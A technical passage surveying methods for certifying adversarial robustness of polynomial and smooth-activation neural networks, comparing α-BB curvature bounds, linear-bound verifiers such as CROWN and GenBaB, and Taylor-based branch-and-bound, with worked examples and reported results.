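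The table also seems to contradict the earlier one. For the degree-two convolutional network on CIFAR10 at 2/255, VPN's verified accuracy is 15.7% in this table and 25.4% in the earlier one. The paper does not explain the difference, but the figures almost certainly belong to two separately trained networks with the same architecture. The network with 25.4% classifies 63.5% of unaltered images correctly, and the one with 15.7% only 57.2%. Verification does not affect this accuracy, so a different time limit cannot explain the gap. It cannot explain the upper bounds of 27.5% and 16.1% either. Extra time can only lower an upper bound, by revealing more counterexamples, yet the network with the higher bound had a 120-second limit, and the default was 60 seconds. VPN's verified accuracy was over 90% of the upper bound on both networks.

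### Why ε, image size and degree matter so much

The gap formula accounts for much of this pattern. With a smallest eigenvalue of $-\lambda$ and the smallest valid uniform shift, the maximum gap for $d$ pixels is at most

$$\tfrac12\,\lambda\, d\,\epsilon^2 .$$

For MNIST, this gap is about $0.27\lambda$ at ε = 0.026 and $35\lambda$ at ε = 0.3. VPN might therefore need a margin 133 times as large at ε = 0.3 to certify an image without splitting. The gap grows even faster with ε for networks above degree two, because a larger box also widens the intervals in the Hessian.

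The formula also depends on the number of pixels. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained three 4×25 networks on STL10 images of different sizes and verified them at ε = 1/255.

| Image size | Inputs | Bound on the gap | Verified accuracy | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96×96 | 27,648 | $0.21\lambda$ | 4.8% | 10.6% |
| 64×64 | 12,288 | $0.094\lambda$ | 11.7% | 12.6% |
| 32×32 | 3,072 | $0.024\lambda$ | 17.9% | 18.0% |

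They suggest that networks trained on smaller images learn more robust representations. That would explain why the upper bound rises, and may also help verification by leaving larger margins. The gap formula gives another reason why the undecided share shrinks from 5.8% to 0.1%, although λ can differ between the three networks. But using the smallest images lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 35.1% to 31.8%.

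Degree does not appear in the formula, so it can only have an effect through the eigenvalue. For example, suppose a hidden unit multiplies $N$ factors, each between 0.5 and 1.5 over the box. Its Hessian has one term for each pair of factors, whose coefficient is the product of the other $N-2$ factors.

| Degree | Pairs | Range of each coefficient | Total width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | exactly 1 | 0 |
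| 3 | 3 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.125 to 3.375 | 32.5 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.016 to 11.4 | 318.5 |

Wider intervals lower the diagonal of the lower bounding Hessian, and on an image these reductions add up over hundreds of pixels. The 5×81 and 8×70 networks have the same number of inputs and nearly the same upper bound on verified accuracy, so an inflated eigenvalue estimate is the most likely reason for the drop from 88.0% to 0.6%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that low-degree networks are often accurate enough, but concede that VPN is still far from verifying the best deep polynomial networks.

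### Algebraic alternatives

Polynomials have exact algebraic structure that a convex underestimator does not use. The 2026 verifier by Alexandr and colleagues computes the Euclidean distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary. They propose measuring the difficulty of this computation by the Euclidean distance degree, which is the number of complex solutions that the equations for the nearest point generally have. Their program has to track at least that many solutions.

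This number depends heavily on the degree of the margin. For a generic quadratic margin with $n$ inputs it is $2n$, or 1,568 for an MNIST image, because solving for the pixels first leaves a single equation of degree $2n$. For a generic cubic margin it is $3(2^n-1)$, which exceeds $10^{236}$ for MNIST. The exact method may therefore be practical for degree-two networks on image-sized inputs, but it needs special structure for higher degrees. Alexandr and colleagues find such structure in lightning self-attention modules, whose decision boundaries have a smaller distance degree than generic cubics with the same number of inputs.

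They also show that the verifier can compare the correct class with one rival at a time, leaving out the other classes' scores. This doesn't change the final distance, and it reduces the system for $k$ classes from $n+k-1$ equations to $n+1$.

Bernstein polynomials give a lower bound that takes less computation than α-BB's. These basis functions are never negative on the box and add up to 1, so a polynomial written in this basis is a weighted average of its coefficients and cannot fall below the smallest one. For the quartic $x^4 - 2x^2$ on $[-2,2]$, the smallest coefficient is $-16$, which is looser than α-BB's bound of $-8$. For images, the number of coefficients is a larger obstacle than the looseness. A polynomial in $d$ inputs has $2^d$ coefficients even if each input appears only to the first power, so a verifier would have to avoid writing them all out.

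### How linear-bound verifiers handle products and smooth functions

Most of the development since 2022 has gone into verifiers based on linear bounds. These enclose each non-linear operation between two linear functions and combine them, working backwards from the margin to the pixels. The result is a linear function $a^\top z + c$ that lies below the margin. If every pixel can move by ε around the image $z_0$, its minimum is

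$$a^\top z_0 + c - \epsilon\sum_i |a_i| .$$

The two-input network from the previous section, with margin $(1+z_1)z_2 - 0.8(1+z_2)z_1 + 0.1$ and inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, can illustrate this. McCormick's planes give a lower bound for the product with the positive sign:

$$(1+z_1)z_2 \;\ge\; 0.4z_1 + 1.4z_2 - 0.16 .$$

The other product needs an upper bound, and there are two planes to choose from, $1.4z_1 + 0.6z_2 - 0.24$ and $1.6z_1 + 0.4z_2 - 0.24$. Using $1.4z_1 + 0.6z_2 - 0.24$ gives a lower bound of 0.068 on the margin, which is exact. Using $1.6z_1 + 0.4z_2 - 0.24$ gives 0.036. A mixture that puts weight α on the plane with the worse result is also valid, and gives

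$$0.068 - 0.032\alpha, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

The α in α-CROWN, the bounding method that β-CROWN builds on, is an adjustable parameter of this sort. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a parameter between 0 and 1 that selects one linear bound from a family. Every bound in the family is valid, so the program can tune α by gradient ascent and stop at any time. The α in α-BB is a curvature with no upper limit, and a value that is too small can produce a false certificate.

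Chiu and colleagues also explain why linear bounds suit boxes better than Euclidean balls. For an image with $n$ inputs, enclosing the ball in a box can make the largest allowed perturbation $\sqrt n$ times as large in Euclidean distance. On a large CIFAR10 network with Euclidean attacks, α-CROWN verified 2.5% of the images, and their own method, which works with the ball directly, verified 63.5%.

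When the first linear bound is inconclusive, the verifier has to split a range of values and bound each part separately. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extended splitting from ReLUs to products, squares, sines and smooth activations. Their method, GenBaB, is part of the verifier α,β-CROWN. It splits the range of a quantity inside the network, such as one factor of a product, whereas VPN splits the range of a pixel. The obvious place to split a ReLU is zero. For other functions, GenBaB works out in advance which split point leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines on its two sides, and stores the results in a table. It chooses which quantity to split by using linear bounds it has already computed to estimate how much each split would improve the final bound.

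Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR10 at ε = 1/255, using up to 100 images per network. They left out images that basic linear bounds could already verify and images with a known counterexample. On a network with sine activations, splitting raised the number of verified images from 4 to 60. Most of this gain came from choosing the right quantity to split, since an older selection rule with splits at the midpoint reached only 9. On a small vision transformer, which contains products and divisions, the number rose from 3 to 72, but splitting only the ReLUs gave 70. They also verified 22 of 23 properties of a network that plans power generation, whose checks involve products, squares and sines, and the remaining property has a counterexample.

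α,β-CROWN came first among the seven tools that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked. The teams' descriptions of their tools mention linear bounds, zonotopes, related sets called star sets, logical search and random sampling. None mentions α-BB. The competition's 25 benchmarks contain no networks of the kind that VPN verifies, and most rely on ReLUs. The power-generation benchmark was in the extended track, which is for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted to put in the regular one.

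Shi and colleagues did not list polynomial networks among their test models either, but GenBaB should in principle handle them because it accepts products. Running it on VPN's own networks would allow a direct comparison, which the β-CROWN figures cannot provide.

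## Certifying networks with smooth activations

α-BB also applies to networks with tanh, sigmoid or softplus activations, because their margins have continuous second derivatives. (Softplus, $\ln(1+e^p)$, is a smooth version of the ReLU.) The underestimator and the search are the same as for polynomial networks, and only the bound on the Hessian changes. It is easier to obtain in one respect. Each of these activations has limits on its slope and curvature that hold for every input, so a single calculation from the weights can give an α that is valid on any box.

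| Activation | Slope | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0 to 1 | $-0.770$ to 0.770 |
| sigmoid | 0 to 0.25 | $-0.096$ to 0.096 |
| softplus | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.25 |

### One hidden layer

With one hidden layer, the margin is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant:

$$g(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x + b_j) + c .$$

Here $w_j$ holds the input weights of hidden unit $j$, and $a_j$ is the difference between the unit's weights in the scores of the correct class and the rival. Differentiating twice gives

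$$\nabla^2 g(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma''(w_j^\top x + b_j)\,w_j w_j^\top .$$

Only the numbers $\sigma''(\cdot)$ depend on the input. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, replace each coefficient $a_j\sigma''$ with the lowest value it can take, $n_j$, and form the matrix

$$N = \sum_j n_j\, w_j w_j^\top .$$

The difference $\nabla^2 g(x) - N$ is a sum of matrices $w_jw_j^\top$ with non-negative coefficients, so it has no negative eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue of $N$ is therefore a lower bound on the Hessian's eigenvalues at every input.

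Take two tanh units with input weights $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, output weights $1$ and $-0.5$, and a constant of 0.25:

$$g(x) = \tanh(x_1+x_2) - 0.5\tanh(x_1-x_2) + 0.25 .$$

The second derivative of tanh is never larger than 0.770 in absolute value, so

$$N = -0.770\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} - 0.385\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian's eigenvalues are $-1.54$ and $-0.77$, so $\alpha = 1.54/2 = 0.77$. On a box of half-width 0.1, the maximum gap is $2 \times 0.77 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0154$.

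If the original input is $(0,0)$, its margin is 0.25. The underestimator increases with both inputs throughout the box, so its minimum is at the corner $(-0.1,-0.1)$, where it equals the margin, 0.053. This positive lower bound certifies the box and is exact. IBP gives a lower bound of only $0.25 - 0.197 - 0.099 = -0.046$.

An interval Hessian would give a larger $\alpha$. All four of its entries range from $-1.155$ to $1.155$, so even Hertz's exact method gives a smallest eigenvalue of $-2.31$ and $\alpha = 1.155$. The bound from $N$ is tighter because $N$ keeps each unit's contribution as a multiple of one fixed matrix, whereas the interval Hessian lets the four entries vary independently. With the same limits on $\sigma''$, the bound from $N$ is never looser than Hertz's, because $N$ is one of the matrices in the interval Hessian.

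The bounds on $\sigma''$ can also be computed for the specific box. In the example, both units receive inputs between $-0.2$ and $0.2$, but the second derivative of tanh is largest in magnitude at about $\pm 0.66$. Within the box it stays within $\pm 0.379$, which halves α to 0.38 and the maximum gap to 0.0076.

The choice of activation also affects α. Softplus is convex, so a softplus unit with a positive output weight adds no downward curvature. If softplus replaces tanh in the example, only the unit with weight $-0.5$ adds downward curvature, and α falls to 0.125.

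Finding the smallest eigenvalue of $N$ takes little computation. As in VPN, the power method needs only products of $N$ with vectors, and each product takes one pass through the input weights and one pass back. For these activations $N$ has no positive eigenvalues, so the method finds the smallest eigenvalue directly and upward curvature cannot inflate α.

### Deeper networks

In a deeper network, a unit's input is no longer linear in $x$. Write $z_I = W_I a_{I-1} + b_I$ for the inputs to the activations in hidden layer $I$, and $a_I = \sigma(z_I)$ for their outputs, with $a_0 = x$. Singla and Feizi show that the Hessian is still a sum with one term per hidden layer:

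$$\nabla^2 g = \sum_I B_I^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\big(F_I * \sigma''(z_I)\big)\,B_I .$$

$B_I$ is the matrix of first derivatives of $z_I$ with respect to the network's input, and $F_I$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to $a_I$. Each unit's curvature is therefore weighted by how strongly the margin depends on that unit and by the square of how strongly the unit depends on the input.

Both factors now vary with the input, so the worst-case trick for one hidden layer no longer gives a simple matrix $N$. Singla and Feizi bound the sizes of the factors instead. Let $s$ and $h$ be the largest absolute values of $\sigma'$ and $\sigma''$, let $\|W\|$ be the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector, and let $w$ hold the output weights of the margin. Then no eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds

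$$K = h\sum_{I} r_I^2\,\max_j S_{I,j}$$

in absolute value. The numbers $r_I$ follow from a forward recursion, and the vectors $S_I$ from a backward one that starts at the last hidden layer:

$$r_1 = \|W_1\|,\quad r_I = s\,\|W_I\|\,r_{I-1}; \qquad S_{\text{last}} = |w|,\quad S_I = s\,|W_{I+1}|^\top S_{I+1}.$$

Since $-K$ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue, α-BB can use $\alpha = K/2$.

This bound gets looser with depth even in the simplest possible network, a chain with one tanh unit per layer and every weight equal to 2:

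| Hidden layers | Largest true curvature | Bound $K$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 26.6 | 37.0 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 108 | 172 | 1.59 |

The recursion treats every unit as if its slope and curvature were both at their maximum, but a tanh is steepest at zero, where its curvature is zero. The bound is looser still in wide networks, because multiplying the norms $\|W_I\|$ treats the direction one layer stretches most as the one the next layer stretches most, and the absolute values in $S_I$ remove cancellation between paths through the network. Singla and Feizi compared $K$ with the largest Hessian eigenvalues they found at test images, and for networks trained in the usual way the gap grew significantly with depth.

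The structure of the bound is not specific to their derivation. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) also bounds a network's curvature by a sum over layers, in which each layer's own curvature is multiplied by a product of slopes. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, give a rule for composing any two smooth functions. For ordinary Euclidean distances it reads

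$$K_{f\circ q} \;\le\; L_f\,K_q + K_f\,L_q^2 .$$

$L$ is a function's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs, and $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of its first derivative. A program can apply the rule one layer at a time. The rule covers networks with several outputs and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. It is more general than the recursion but not necessarily tighter, since it also gives 37.0 for the chain with two hidden layers.

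### From the box to the ball

Singla and Feizi certify against attacks with a limited total size, so the adversary's reach is a ball of radius $r$ around the original input $x_0$. They begin with the Lagrangian of the constrained problem, a standard device that moves a constraint into the objective with a multiplier $\eta \ge 0$:

$$g(x) + \frac{\eta}{2}\big(\|x-x_0\|^2 - r^2\big).$$

If $m$ is a lower bound on the Hessian's eigenvalues, this function is convex for every $\eta \ge -m$. The bracket is negative inside the ball, so the function lies below the margin there, and the two are equal on the ball's boundary.

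This is the α-BB construction with $\eta = 2\alpha$. On a cube with half-width $\epsilon$ around $x_0$, the uniform α-BB term is

$$\alpha\sum_{i=1}^d\big((x_i-x_{0i})^2-\epsilon^2\big) = \frac{\eta}{2}\big(\|x-x_0\|^2 - d\epsilon^2\big),$$

which is the Lagrangian term for the sphere through the cube's corners. Singla and Feizi reach the formula through duality, and neither their derivation nor their discussion of related work mentions α-BB.

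The maximum gap on the ball is $\eta r^2/2$, again at the centre. On the enclosing cube, with half-width $r$, it is $d$ times as large, so for a 784-pixel image, moving from the cube to the ball divides the gap by 784. However, the ball is a much weaker threat model, since the cube's corners are $28r$ from the centre.

For each $\eta \geq -m$, Singla and Feizi minimise the Lagrangian over all inputs, including those outside the ball, and then take the $\eta$ with the highest minimum. Raising $\eta$ above $-m$ moves the minimiser towards the ball. By strong duality for convex problems, the highest minimum equals the minimum over the ball of the underestimator with $\eta = -m$, the smallest shift that the eigenvalue bound permits. The dual problem therefore gives exactly the α-BB bound, with the ball in place of the box.

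The bound is exact if the underestimator's minimiser is on the sphere, since the gap is zero there. On a box the gap is zero only at the corners, so a ball gives the method a better chance of an exact answer. Low curvature makes an exact answer likely. If $M$ is an upper bound on the eigenvalues, the gradient of the underestimator changes by at most $(M-m)r$ between the centre and any other point of the ball. If the norm of the margin's gradient at $x_0$ is greater than $(M-m)r$, the underestimator's gradient can't be zero inside the ball, so its minimum must be on the sphere.

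The same duality gives a certified radius directly. To find the nearest point where the two classes have equal scores, Singla and Feizi minimise

$$\tfrac12\|x-x_0\|^2 + \eta\,g(x), \qquad -\frac1M \le \eta \le -\frac1m ,$$

which is convex throughout this range of $\eta$. They then choose the $\eta$ that makes the minimum as high as possible. For positive $\eta$, dividing by $\eta$ gives the margin plus a quadratic again, now with the shift $1/\eta$. The program searches for $\eta$ by bisection, with up to 30 values and up to 20 update steps for each, so one image and one rival class take at most 600 gradient evaluations.

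If the margin at the final point $x_c$ is zero, $x_c$ is the closest counterexample and $\|x_c - x_0\|$ is the exact robustness radius. If $\eta$ reaches its upper limit while the margin at $x_c$ is still positive, $\|x_c - x_0\|$ is a valid but conservative radius, because the dual value $\tfrac12\|x_c-x_0\|^2 + \eta g(x_c)$ would certify a larger one. Singla and Feizi report $\|x_c - x_0\|$ in both cases.

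### Training with a curvature penalty

A network trained only for accuracy has no reason to keep $K$ small. Singla and Feizi therefore add $K$ to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \gamma K .$$

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for assigning low probability to the correct class, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the curvature term. Gradient descent on this loss needs the derivative of each norm $\|W\|$, which is $uv^\top$ for the unit vectors $u$ and $v$ that satisfy $Wv = \|W\|u$. The weights hardly change in one training step, so the program updates $u$ and $v$ with a single step of the power method. A stronger version, Curvature-based Robust Training (CRT), keeps the curvature term but replaces the original images with the worst inputs found by solving the dual problem.

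The table gives results for sigmoid networks on MNIST, with 1,024 units per hidden layer and $\gamma = 0.01$. The certified accuracies are for a radius of 0.5. The baseline for the mean certified radius is CROWN, a verifier based on linear bounds.

| Hidden layers | Training | Accuracy | Certified | Mean radius, curvature | Mean radius, CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | standard | 98.4% | 54.2% | 0.485 | 0.284 |
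| 1 | penalty | 98.1% | 83.5% | 0.847 | 0.325 |
| 1 | CRT | 98.6% | 95.6% | 1.547 | 0.431 |
| 2 | standard | 98.4% | 0.0% | 0.069 | 0.246 |
| 2 | penalty | 97.7% | 88.3% | 1.078 | 0.398 |
| 2 | CRT | 97.2% | 95.0% | – | – |
| 3 | standard | 98.4% | 0.0% | 0.005 | 0.195 |
| 3 | penalty | 97.4% | 89.6% | 1.053 | 0.406 |
| 3 | CRT | 97.8% | 93.4% | 1.062 | 0.403 |

(For two hidden layers, the paper prints identical radii for the penalty and for CRT, which looks like a copying error, so the table leaves out the second pair.)

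Without the penalty, the curvature method beats CROWN only on the network with one hidden layer. With three hidden layers, its radius is about 40 times smaller than CROWN's. Training with the penalty reverses this and lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. It also increases CROWN's radii, but much less. The curvature method therefore suits networks trained with the penalty and is a poor choice for certifying an existing deep network.

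The penalty also makes exact answers common. At a radius of 0.5, solving the dual problem gave the provably worst perturbation for 5% of inputs on a standard sigmoid network with one hidden layer, and for none on deeper ones. With penalties between 0.03 and 0.07, it did so for every input at all three depths. It also gave the closest counterexample for 44%, 23% and 20% of inputs, compared with about 2% or less without the penalty. Accuracy fell more under these stronger penalties, to 95.2% with three hidden layers. Singla and Feizi point out that even checking whether a given perturbation is the worst one is computationally infeasible in general for ReLU networks, and take this as an argument for smooth activations.

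At the larger radius of 1.58, they compared CRT on softplus networks with two methods for training certifiably robust networks, COAP and CROWN-IBP:

| Hidden layers | CRT, certified | Best rival, certified | CRT, accuracy | Best rival, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.8% | 45.0% | 98.7% | 89.5% |
| 2 | 57.8% | 44.7% | 97.4% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 53.2% | 44.7% | 95.6% | 90.2% |

On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, the lead was only 1.5 to 6 percentage points. CRT's certified accuracy on MNIST falls with depth even though the penalty is five to seven times stronger on the deeper networks, which fits the loosening of $K$. The comparison omits CIFAR10 because shallow fully connected networks perform poorly on it.

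These percentages may overstate robustness because Singla and Feizi, unless they specify otherwise, test only the class with the second-highest score as the rival. The nearest decision boundary can belong to another class, so a complete certificate has to cover all nine rival classes. The mean radii come from 150 randomly chosen images.

For one hidden layer, they also tried bounds on $\sigma''$ that hold only near the image. They computed a radius from the global bounds, recomputed the bounds within that radius, and repeated this five times. The mean radius rose from 0.50 to 0.58 for a standard network, but only from 1.57 to 1.60 after CRT. A certificate of this type is valid only within the ball where its curvature bound holds, so the safe result is the smaller of the last two radii. For deeper networks, a straightforward local version gave no significant improvement.

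### The same penalty for shifts in the data

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) had already used a quadratic penalty of this sort for a different guarantee, a bound on a model's average loss when the data distribution shifts. The adversary may choose any distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the original, where the distance is the lowest average cost of moving the data from one distribution to the other.

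For each data point $z_0$ they solve

$$\phi_\gamma(z_0) = \max_z\,\big\{\ell(z) - \gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $c$ the cost of moving $z_0$ to $z$, typically a squared distance. The worst average loss is then at most $\gamma\rho$ plus the average of $\phi_\gamma$, for any $\gamma \ge 0$. This is α-BB turned upside down. The adversary maximises, so the quadratic has to make the loss concave, and it does so if $\gamma$ is at least the Lipschitz constant of the loss's gradient (with the cost scaled to have a curvature of at least 1). Gradient ascent can then find the maximum.

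The result limits an average over the data, so it doesn't certify any individual image. Its guarantee also depends on concavity, which Sinha and colleagues say can be "approximately verified" by computing Hessians at the training points. If $\gamma$ is too small to ensure concavity somewhere between those points, gradient ascent may miss the true maximum and the stated limit may be too low. For some networks, the bounds Singla and Feizi published three years later could be used to choose a $\gamma$ that ensures concavity everywhere, but a deep network might need a $\gamma$ so large that the term $\gamma\rho$ makes the result useless.

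### Certificates without a minimisation

Entesari and colleagues replaced the iterative search for a radius with a formula. Let $G$ be the length of the margin's gradient at the original input and $K$ a curvature bound. At a distance $r$ from the input, the margin is at least $g(x_0) - Gr - \tfrac12Kr^2$, so it stays positive up to

$$r = \frac{\sqrt{G^2 + 2K\,g(x_0)} - G}{K}.$$

The traditional alternative uses only the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the margin and certifies a radius of $g(x_0)/L$. Either this radius or the one from the curvature formula can be larger, depending on the input. For the tanh example, $K = 1.54$ and $L = 1.58$. At $(0,0)$ the gradient has its maximum length, so using the local gradient gives no advantage, and the curvature formula gives a radius of 0.148, less than the Lipschitz radius of 0.158. At $(0.6, 0.4)$ the first unit is flatter, the gradient's length is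 0.90, and the curvature formula gives 0.65, more than the Lipschitz radius of 0.58.

A change of sign turns the formula into a guarantee for the attacker. If $G^2 \ge 2K\,g(x_0)$, there are inputs that favour the rival at any distance beyond

$$\frac{G - \sqrt{G^2 - 2K\,g(x_0)}}{K}.$$

At $(0,0)$ this is 0.173, so the true distance to the decision boundary is between 0.158 and 0.173. (It is about 0.160.)

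Entesari and colleagues also tighten the constants by anchoring them, which means comparing the original input with every other input instead of all pairs of inputs. For tanh at an input of 2, the anchored Lipschitz constant is below 0.582, while the global one is 1.

### Adding splitting

*Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, by Sharifi and Fazlyab, applies the same idea to boxes and adds branch and bound. The aim is reachability analysis, which encloses all the outputs a network can produce from a set of inputs. When a network steers a vehicle, for example, a verifier can enclose the vehicle's possible positions at each time step and check that none touches an obstacle.

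For a box with centre $c$ and half-widths $D_i$, their bound on a function $g$ is

$$g(x) \;\ge\; g(c) - \sum_i D_i\left|\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}(c)\right| - \frac K2\sum_i D_i^2 .$$

The last term equals the maximum gap of α-BB with $\alpha = K/2$. At the centre $c$, the α-BB underestimator equals $g(c)$ minus that gap and has the same gradient as $g$. The right-hand side is therefore the minimum over the box of the underestimator's tangent at $c$. A convex function lies above its tangents, so α-BB with the same $K$ is never looser than this bound. On the tanh example, α-BB gives 0.053 and the tangent gives 0.035. But the tangent needs only one gradient, while α-BB requires solving a convex problem for every part of the box.

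Sharifi and Fazlyab find $K$ for one hidden layer with a matrix bound like $N$. For deeper networks they start from the Hessian formula of Singla and Feizi but estimate the slopes more carefully. An activation whose slope is between 0 and $\beta$ equals a linear function with slope $\beta/2$ plus a remainder whose slope is between $-\beta/2$ and $\beta/2$. The program multiplies the matrices of the linear parts before it takes a norm, so opposing effects in successive layers can cancel. For one hidden layer, this Lipschitz constant lies between half the simple product of norms and the full product. In their small example it falls only from 6.22 to 6.09. The slopes and curvatures are also local, because IBP or CROWN first limits the range of each unit's input.

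The search picks the part with the weakest bound and splits it along its longest side. For each part, it uses the better of the curvature bound and a plain Lipschitz bound. Sharifi and Fazlyab compared this method with ReachLipBnB, which uses only Lipschitz bounds, on two networks that imitate a conventional controller. One steers a simple system with two inputs, and the other steers a quadrotor with six inputs.

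| System | Bound | Branches | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs | Lipschitz only | 1,900 | 0.95 |
| 2 inputs | with curvature | 600 | 0.40 |
| Quadrotor, 6 inputs | Lipschitz only | 4.89 million | 679 |
| Quadrotor, 6 inputs | with curvature | 0.93 million | 386 |

Better Lipschitz constants reduce the work further. Computing them with semidefinite programming took 7.4 seconds instead of 0.16 on the quadrotor, but it halved both the number of branches and the total time. On the smaller system, the extra computation took more time than it saved.

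Another experiment used other bounding methods in the same search, for a single time step of the smaller system. CROWN needed no splitting but took 3.3 seconds, while the curvature bound needed 3.5 branches on average and took 0.04 seconds. CROWN's bound was therefore tighter on this problem. Part of the time difference may be fixed overhead, which would matter less on a large network.

The method still scales poorly with depth. On random tanh networks with one, two and three hidden layers, it took 0.05, 1.9 and 47.5 seconds. Polynomial zonotopes, which enclose the outputs in curved sets, took at most 0.17 seconds, although Sharifi and Fazlyab describe their own method's enclosures as tight. The control problems also have at most six inputs, so splitting works much better on them than on images.

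*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, by Entesari and Fazlyab, adds one more derivative. The method, HITAB, computes the actual Hessian at the centre of each part and bounds how fast the Hessian can change. Write $T$ for the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian, $|D|$ for the length of the vector of half-widths, and $\mu$ for the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the centre after each input has been rescaled by its half-width. With $n$ inputs, the bound is

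$$g(x) \;\ge\; g(c) - \sum_i D_i\left|\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}(c)\right| - \frac n2\max\{0,-\mu\} - \frac T6\,|D|^3 .$$

The program finds $T$ from the weights by another layer-by-layer recursion. It computes the Lipschitz, curvature and HITAB bounds for each part and keeps the best. HITAB's advantage should be greatest on small parts, where the cubic term is negligible.

α-BB could use $T$ as well. No point of the box is farther than $|D|$ from the centre, so the smallest eigenvalue anywhere in the box is at least the smallest eigenvalue at the centre minus $T|D|$. Half of any shortfall below zero is a valid α. Unlike the global $K$, this estimate approaches the true curvature as the parts shrink. The paper does not make this connection, and its reference list contains no work on α-BB.

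Entesari and Fazlyab tested HITAB on the quadrotor against the curvature bound of Sharifi and Fazlyab, averaging ten runs:

| Tolerance | Bound | Branches | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | curvature | 908,000 | 320 ± 13 |
| 0.01 | HITAB | 120,000 | 109 ± 12 |
| 0.001 | curvature | 1,613,000 | 555 ± 45 |
| 0.001 | HITAB | 435,000 | 531 ± 37 |

At the looser tolerance, HITAB reduced the number of branches by a factor of 7.6 and was about three times as fast. At the tighter one, it reduced them by a factor of 3.7, but each branch took about 3.6 times as long, so the difference in time is within the variation between runs. The smaller reduction in branches is surprising, since a tighter tolerance means smaller parts. One possible reason is that the formula takes the worst case of the slope term and the Hessian term separately, even if they occur at different points. The resulting error shrinks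 only with the square of the width, as with the simpler curvature bound.

Neither test shows how these methods compare with the strongest linear-bound verifiers on smooth networks. Entesari and Fazlyab cite GenBaB but compare their method only with the earlier curvature bound. Because GenBaB splits inside the network, it does not depend on having few inputs, and it has succeeded on image classifiers much larger than the quadrotor's controller.

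## Checking that a certificate is valid

α-BB's guarantee assumes a true bound on the curvature, the exact minimum of the underestimator, and arithmetic without rounding. A program has to approximate all of these, and if an approximation errs in the unsafe direction, the program reports a lower bound that it has not proved. The output looks the same either way, so a reader has to check how the program obtained it.

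### Curvature measured at sample points

Perrett, Wood and Brown (2023), in *A max-affine spline approximation of neural networks using the Legendre transform*, add a quadratic to a network for a different purpose, which is to approximate the network with planes. Their method requires convex and concave functions. Adding $c\,x^\top x$ to the network's output makes it convex if $c$ is large enough, subtracting the same term makes it concave, and the average of the two is the original network. Computing the Hessian everywhere takes too much computation, so they evaluate the Hessian only at the data points and set $c$ from the most extreme eigenvalue they find. No finite $c$ can offset the kinks in a ReLU network, so for these networks they use the constant from a sigmoid network trained on the same task.

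Estimating the curvature only at the data points is good enough for approximation. On MNIST, the planes' test accuracy is 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points lower than that of the original networks. A certificate needs a curvature bound that also holds between the data points, where the curvature may be lower than at any of them.

A tilted version of the quartic shows what can go wrong. Let the margin be

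$$g(x) = x^4 - 2x^2 + 0.3x + 1.1, \qquad -2 \le x \le 2,$$

and suppose a program samples the second derivative at $-2$, 1 and 2. It finds 44, 8 and 44, concludes that the margin is convex, and sets α to zero. A descent from $x=1$ stops near 0.96, where the margin is 0.39, and the program certifies the network. At $x=-1$ the margin is $-0.2$.

If α grows when the program samples more points, the certificate may be invalid. Computing α from a bound that covers the entire box, such as an interval Hessian or a curvature bound computed from the weights, fixes this. Samples can also support a proof if the program has a bound on how fast the Hessian can change between them.

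Sampling is still useful for finding mistakes. If any point $x$ in the box and any unit vector $v$ satisfy

$$v^\top \nabla^2 g(x)\, v < -2\alpha ,$$

then a uniform shift of α is too small. This test also catches a missing factor of 2, which is an easy mistake to make because $\alpha x^2$ adds $2\alpha$ to the second derivative. Perrett and colleagues' example for a single sigmoid has such a slip, along with a misplaced decimal point, and adds a curvature of 1.92 where 0.096 would do. Their mistakes are on the safe side, but a factor of 2 lost in the other direction would make α invalid.

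### A power method that stops early

For a symmetric matrix $M$ and a unit vector $v$, write $v$ as a combination of eigenvectors with coefficients $c_i$. Then

$$\|Mv\|^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i^2 c_i^2 \;\le\; \rho(M)^2 ,$$

since the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. The power method therefore approaches the spectral radius from below, and a verifier that sets α to half the estimate gets an α that is too small relative to $\rho/2$.

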